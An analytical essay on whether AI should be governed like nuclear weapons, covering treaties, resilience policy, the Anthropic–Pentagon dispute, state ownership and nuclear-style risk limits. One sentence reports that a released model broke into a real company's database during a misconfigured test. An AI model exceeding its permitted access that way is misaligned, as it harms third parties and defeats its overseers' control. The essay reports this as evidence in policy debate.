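Companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two, according to Klyman and Piliero. Nuclear weapons began differently, though companies were involved there too. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the wartime reactors that made America's plutonium, but it worked under contract, and the government owned the reactors, the plutonium and the bombs.

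Governments can also take responsibility for companies they don't own. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, each country is responsible for what its companies do in space. Klyman and Piliero suggest a similar rule for AI, which would give governments a reason to supervise their developers closely. Such a rule works only if somebody can show whose system caused the harm, which is much easier with a falling satellite than with a computer worm.

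Klyman and Piliero also describe nuclear governance as a response to the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whereas AI has not caused mass deaths. Afina and Lewis wrote in 2023 that there was "no hard scientific evidence" of an existential and catastrophic risk from AI, while nuclear weapons had posed a known and quantifiable one from early on. The nuclear risk is less certain than this implies. Afina and Lewis cite calculations that fewer than 100 weapons could destroy the conditions for human habitation, but Vermeer and his colleagues doubted that even the world's entire arsenal would kill everyone. Governments have signed nuclear treaties without settling that disagreement.

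Röhrlich thinks it is too simple to say that the shock of 1945 convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several people who shaped the early nuclear age believed they couldn't stop the spread. The dates support her, because the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all tested bombs before governments agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 23 years after Hiroshima. Governments also don't always need a disaster before they agree to limits. In the Outer Space Treaty, they banned nuclear weapons from orbit before anyone had stationed one there. That was easier because no country had to give up a weapon it already relied on, whereas an AI treaty might well require developers to give up something profitable.

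Klyman and Piliero prefer agreements that limit what states do with a technology rather than who has it. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for encounters between their ships, including advance notice of dangerous manoeuvres, and Klyman and Piliero suggest similar notice of large AI training runs. Another example is the 2015 promise by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property by hacking, though by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. Klyman and Piliero also quote Jason Matheny, a former White House official, who wants an AI equivalent of the permissive action link, the lock on nuclear weapons, because it is a safety device that each side would want the other to use. A study by Ding, which Hatz reviews, suggests that sharing such devices may be difficult, because sharing a complex safety technology requires close cooperation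 that may reveal secrets, and therefore a good deal of trust.

Dropping the nuclear model doesn't necessarily mean lighter regulation. Afina and Lewis recommend learning from the US Food and Drug Administration, as does AI Frontiers. A company generally can't sell a new medicine in the United States until the agency approves it, which is stricter than any rule American AI developers now face. Other critics of the nuclear comparison particularly want to avoid that kind of licence.

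### Building resilience instead

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should concentrate on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They reject non-proliferation altogether.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model lacks the information needed to identify misuse. A salesman and a thief may use exactly the same words to request a persuasive email to a company's accounts department. The thief's own software chooses the victims, sends the emails and uses the stolen passwords, so the model never receives the whole plan. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences, such as filters that catch suspicious emails and browsers that block fake websites, to come later in the attack. In biology, they would rely on controlling materials and screening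 orders. These defences also work against criminals who don't use AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) sets out the drawbacks of restricting access to AI models. Nuclear non-proliferation has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even though bombs depend on a material that is hard to obtain. Kapoor and Narayanan think that widely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. To maintain that gap, a government would have to license new models and restrict open ones, and they ask whether it would then restrict researchers' movements as well. They call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who didn't cause them, and bypasses the normal process of government.

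Critics of the nuclear comparison give two examples from the history of computing. The first is encryption software. In the 1990s the American government restricted its export and investigated a programmer for releasing some, because officials feared that criminals would use it. The government later lifted most of the restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption. The second example is programs that search automatically for software flaws. They have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. They became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. But these programs only find flaws, while an AI agent can also exploit them and steal data, so defenders' past success is limited evidence about the future.

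Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge the main weakness of their plan. It requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and large numbers of schools, hospitals and small businesses to improve their security, and they doubt that the federal government is good at organising this. Restrictions are politically attractive because a president can often impose them alone and the burden falls on the companies that create the risk. If a government is too slow to build defences, a plan that relies on them won't protect people.

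The two policies also work better together. Suppose the best laboratories develop a dangerous ability today, restrictions keep it from the public for six months, and criminals who have it do the same amount of harm each month until society has a defence. If defences take six months to build, there is no harm. If they take 24 months, the restrictions reduce the exposed period from 24 months to 18, preventing a quarter of the harm. If nobody builds defences, restrictions only delay the harm. Kapoor and Narayanan accept part of this reasoning, since they think testing models before release could give defenders more time.

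Restriction is therefore the better policy when few organisations have an ability, others would need years to copy it, and a single use could do irreversible damage. A model that could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus would meet the third condition, but probably wouldn't meet the second for long. Resilience is better when the ability is already widespread, defences are quick to build and victims can recover their losses, as with much fraud. Resilience also helps after a dangerous model is on the internet, when restriction no longer does.

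People can support resilience without believing that AI is an ordinary technology. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls that belief "deeply wrong" but accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right, because slowing down defenders is especially dangerous when attackers are improving quickly. The belief matters more for rogue systems. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a system that lacks common sense to fail in minor jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones. Claude Mythos 5 did well enough at ordinary work for Anthropic to release it, yet in a misconfigured test it broke into a real company's database. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that making powerful AI widely available, which they favour to prevent concentrations of power, could unleash an uncontrollable superintelligence if one is possible.

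### Who should own it

Private companies are not allowed to own nuclear weapons, so anyone who thinks AI is just as dangerous has to explain why companies should be allowed to own it. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that letting China buy advanced Nvidia chips was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". His company's dispute with the Pentagon that winter led several commentators to use the comparison against him.

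Under its original contract with Anthropic, the Pentagon had to follow the same usage policy as other customers, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*. In January the Pentagon asked to use the models for "all lawful purposes" instead. Anthropic wanted guarantees that the military would not use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without a human decision. The Pentagon refused and threatened consequences, which observers took to include cancelling the contract, forcing the company to comply under the Defense Production Act of 1950, and declaring it a "supply chain risk". Congress had created that last power in 2018 to keep parts from companies such as China's Huawei out of American military equipment.

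At the end of February President Trump announced that federal agencies would stop using Anthropic's products over six months (*AI #158*), and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. A day later the military reportedly used Anthropic's AI in its air strikes on Iran (WBUR, 2026). If so, commanders probably did not consider the software itself a danger. *Concerning Macrostrategic Implications of Fable 5 Export* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later in the year called his department's ban on the company "permanent".

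Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued that the government's hostility to Anthropic followed from Amodei's own comparison of AI with nuclear weapons. Gruber (2026) quotes the main passage. Thompson started from the premise that international law ultimately depends on power. In his view, some weapons are powerful enough to limit what the United States can do, which is why it can bomb Iran but not North Korea. If AI is that powerful, a company that sets terms for the military is building a rival to it. He concluded that either Anthropic would leave decisions about military use to Congress and the president, or the government would destroy the company or remove Amodei. *Higher Powers and Lower Macs*, a summary on Stratechery, called Anthropic's concerns legitimate but its position "intolerable".

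The journalist Nilay Patel called this "a full-throated case for fascism", while Gruber read it as a case against rule by corporations. Gruber also noticed that Congress had played no part in the dispute. That is a problem for Thompson's argument for obeying the government, which relies on elected politicians deciding how to use the technology.

Noah Smith reached much the same conclusion in *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, on his blog Noahpinion. He argues that a state must have a monopoly on force, since it can't enforce its laws against a private army that could defeat it. Americans can own guns, but not nuclear bombs or tanks with working main guns. Smith thinks that if AI becomes as powerful as its makers expect, no state will let them keep control of it. The venture capital firm a16z imagines a similar case in *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, where a company called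 McBombalds has its own nuclear arsenal and assures everyone that they can trust its executives.

Thompson and Smith both rely on a forecast of how powerful AI will become. Thompson wrote that current models are obviously not powerful enough to rival the American military. Punishing a company for power it may have one day is precautionary. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the action against Anthropic as a worrying example of government control.

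Even if the forecast is right, it doesn't justify the punishment. Dean Ball, whom Smith quotes at length, thinks that the military probably shouldn't accept such limits from a supplier, but that the rational response was to cancel the contract. By threatening to ruin the company, the government warned every other business that it could take whatever it wanted in the name of national security. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, who also defends Anthropic against the charge of being undemocratic, objects that Hegseth could have ended the contract but chose to isolate the company from its business partners.

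Dwarkesh Patel, another podcaster, would have refused the deal too. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, published by the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026, he writes that an army can't let a private supplier switch off technology its operations depend on. But he rejects the nuclear comparison for two reasons. First, a bomb does one thing, whereas AI is more like industrialisation, which changed the whole economy. Industrialisation also led to chemical weapons and aerial bombing, and free societies responded by restricting those uses, without giving the state control of every factory. Patel wants the law to treat AI the same way, by banning destructive acts such as cyberattacks and limiting the government's own use of AI. Second, several competitors could have supplied the Pentagon, so it had little reason to coerce Anthropic.

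The history of American industry supports giving the state power over private companies in an emergency, provided the legislature grants it. In 1942 the government stopped the production of civilian cars and had the manufacturers make tanks and aircraft. But when President Truman seized the steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he couldn't do so without authority from Congress.

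Patel's proposal also has a gap, because killing people with a virus is already illegal and the threat of prison won't deter somebody who expects to die in the attack. Besides punishing destructive acts, industrial societies license explosives and track some dangerous chemicals. The equivalent for AI might be to check who uses models with advanced biological abilities, a restriction on access that most users would never notice.

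Patel has a better argument for laws that limit the government. The United States has about 100 million surveillance cameras. Suppose a model examined one frame from each camera every ten seconds, at 1,000 tokens (the small units in which models process data) per frame and 10 cents per million tokens. This would cost roughly $30 billion a year. Patel assumes that the price falls tenfold each year, so after three years it would cost $30 million a year. An open model could do the work, so Anthropic's refusal would make no difference. Only a law could prevent the surveillance, and the government would have to obey that law.

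Patel agrees with Thompson that if only one entity could build armies of robots and superhuman hackers, and its lead might let it take over the world, that entity should not be a private company. They therefore disagree mostly about how many companies will have the most powerful systems. The Pentagon would not necessarily be a safe owner either. Patel thinks nobody is qualified to manage the development of superintelligence, and a government that owned the only such system would be well placed to carry out the kind of coup that Davidson and his co-authors describe.

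Derek Thompson asked Clark why Anthropic applies the nuclear comparison to exports and treaties but not to its own ownership of AI. Clark answered that AI is like a factory that makes cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons at once, and that society has to decide which products may leave it. American nuclear law partly supports him. The government at first kept a monopoly on nuclear technology, but since 1954 it has let companies own reactors under licence while keeping the bombs for itself. Taken literally, the nuclear comparison implies that the state should own the weapons and that private owners may hold the rest under licence.

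The same model weights can both fill in a spreadsheet and plan a cyberattack, which is a problem for Clark because the state can't take over the dangerous product and leave the harmless one. Anthropic's position can still be consistent, because export controls and state ownership depend on different similarities between AI and nuclear weapons. Export controls make sense if chips would give a hostile state a large military advantage, but state ownership needs a further justification, such as a technology with no important civilian use or a single company that nobody else can match.

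### Slow damage and nuclear safety standards

*Today's AI Threat*, an article from CISAC, a centre for security studies at Stanford University, argues that comparing AI to the immediate effects of a nuclear attack encourages the "all-or-nothing thinking" that made the arms race more dangerous. It proposes nuclear winter as a better comparison. Smoke from burning cities would block sunlight, and harvests would fail in countries that no bomb had hit. The article predicts that AI will disrupt society in a similarly complex and uncertain way, for example through disinformation and fake media that weaken people's trust in what they see.

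An estimate that counts only the immediate effects of a nuclear war can miss most of the deaths. In 2022, Xia and colleagues modelled several nuclear wars. In the worst, between the United States and Russia, 360 million people died directly, and more than five billion had no food by the end of the second year.

This is a fair criticism of anyone who asks only whether AI will kill everybody, since they might overlook a year of rapidly increasing fraud. But slow harms are hard to trace to a cause. The article attributes rising polarisation to social media algorithms, while Narayanan and Kapoor describe the research on the harms of social media as inconclusive. Nuclear winter is also an odd model for gradual damage, because it would follow a war everyone had noticed. Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating harms fits disinformation better. Some AI disasters could also be sudden, such as a fault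 in a model that thousands of hospitals use.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) raise a different objection, that AI companies use the language of nuclear danger without accepting nuclear safety standards. They describe the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped develop the Hiroshima bomb and later pioneered the numerical analysis of risk. Starr proposed that nuclear power should expose people to a risk of death no higher than about 1 in 10,000 a year, similar to the risks they accept in everyday life, and that designers should aim for 1 in 100 million. He also thought that in a democracy, engineers should calculate the risks and the public's representatives should decide which to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies now do both, and use a supposed arms race with China to justify putting unproven systems into military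 use.

The thresholds in American AI law and company policy don't resolve this objection, because they specify how severe a harm has to be, not how likely it is allowed to be. To decide whether a system is safe enough, an engineer needs a limit on likelihood, such as Starr's limits on the probability of death.

In a population of 340 million, the hospital fault's 100 expected deaths a year mean a risk of about 3 in 10 million per person, which is well below Starr's upper limit but about thirty times his design target. Hinton suggested a 10 per cent chance of extinction within twenty years, or about 1 in 200 a year for everyone, which is fifty times the upper limit. An executive who believes that estimate could not meet the standard Starr proposed for a power station. The hospital's average risk also doesn't show that all 10,000 patients could die in one event, and safety regulators often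 set separate limits for accidents with many victims.

Khlaaf and Myers West present the nuclear age as a better example than it was. Starr proposed his limits for power stations, and at Goldsboro a single switch may have prevented a hydrogen bomb from exploding. The risk of an AI model is also much harder to calculate than that of a reactor. Engineers can combine the known failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has equivalent figures for a language model given an unfamiliar request. Khlaaf and Myers West could reply that a system whose risk nobody can calculate doesn't belong in a weapon, and that is a strong argument. But applying the same rule to every chatbot would keep many harmless products off the market, so it makes sense to start with military systems and critical infrastructure.

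### What each inference needs

The table lists the main conclusions people draw from the nuclear comparison. Each depends on a different similarity between the two technologies, so one may be right even if another is wrong.

| Inference | Likeness it needs | Whether the likeness holds |
|---|---|---|
| AI can deserve strict precautions even if it has no goals and won't end humanity | Accidents or misuse can do very great harm | Partly: AI has contributed to large thefts and damaging break-ins, but not yet to mass deaths |
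| Governments can limit AI by controlling chips | Developers need a scarce physical input | Partly: it holds for training and large-scale use, but not for copying |
| Inspectors can check that states keep an AI treaty | Forbidden work leaves physical evidence | Partly: it holds for large data centres, but not for small computers running existing models |
| A developer that keeps its model's weights secret can keep its abilities from spreading | Customers can't learn to make the product by using it | No: distillation lets them imitate it |
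| Countries can share the benefits without the dangers | Peaceful and harmful uses are separable | Weakly: states had to negotiate the nuclear boundary too, but they could measure enrichment |
| Threats of sabotage can keep the peace between rivals | Each side can recognise the danger in time and respond effectively | Doubtful: progress is gradual, and a developer can resume work from a saved copy |
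| A disaster would lead governments to agree on controls | Hiroshima led directly to effective treaties | No: the Non-Proliferation Treaty took another 23 years |
| The state should own the most powerful AI | It is purely a weapon, or one company has an unmatched lead | No at present: AI has many civilian uses and several companies compete, though a single company could pull ahead |
| Policy should concentrate on one sudden catastrophe | Most of the harm would come at once | Uncertain: some disasters could be sudden, but fraud and loss of trust build up gradually |
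| Developers should show that risks are below a fixed limit | Failures can kill people who never agreed to the risk | Yes for systems in weapons, hospitals and power grids, though nobody can yet calculate the risk reliably |
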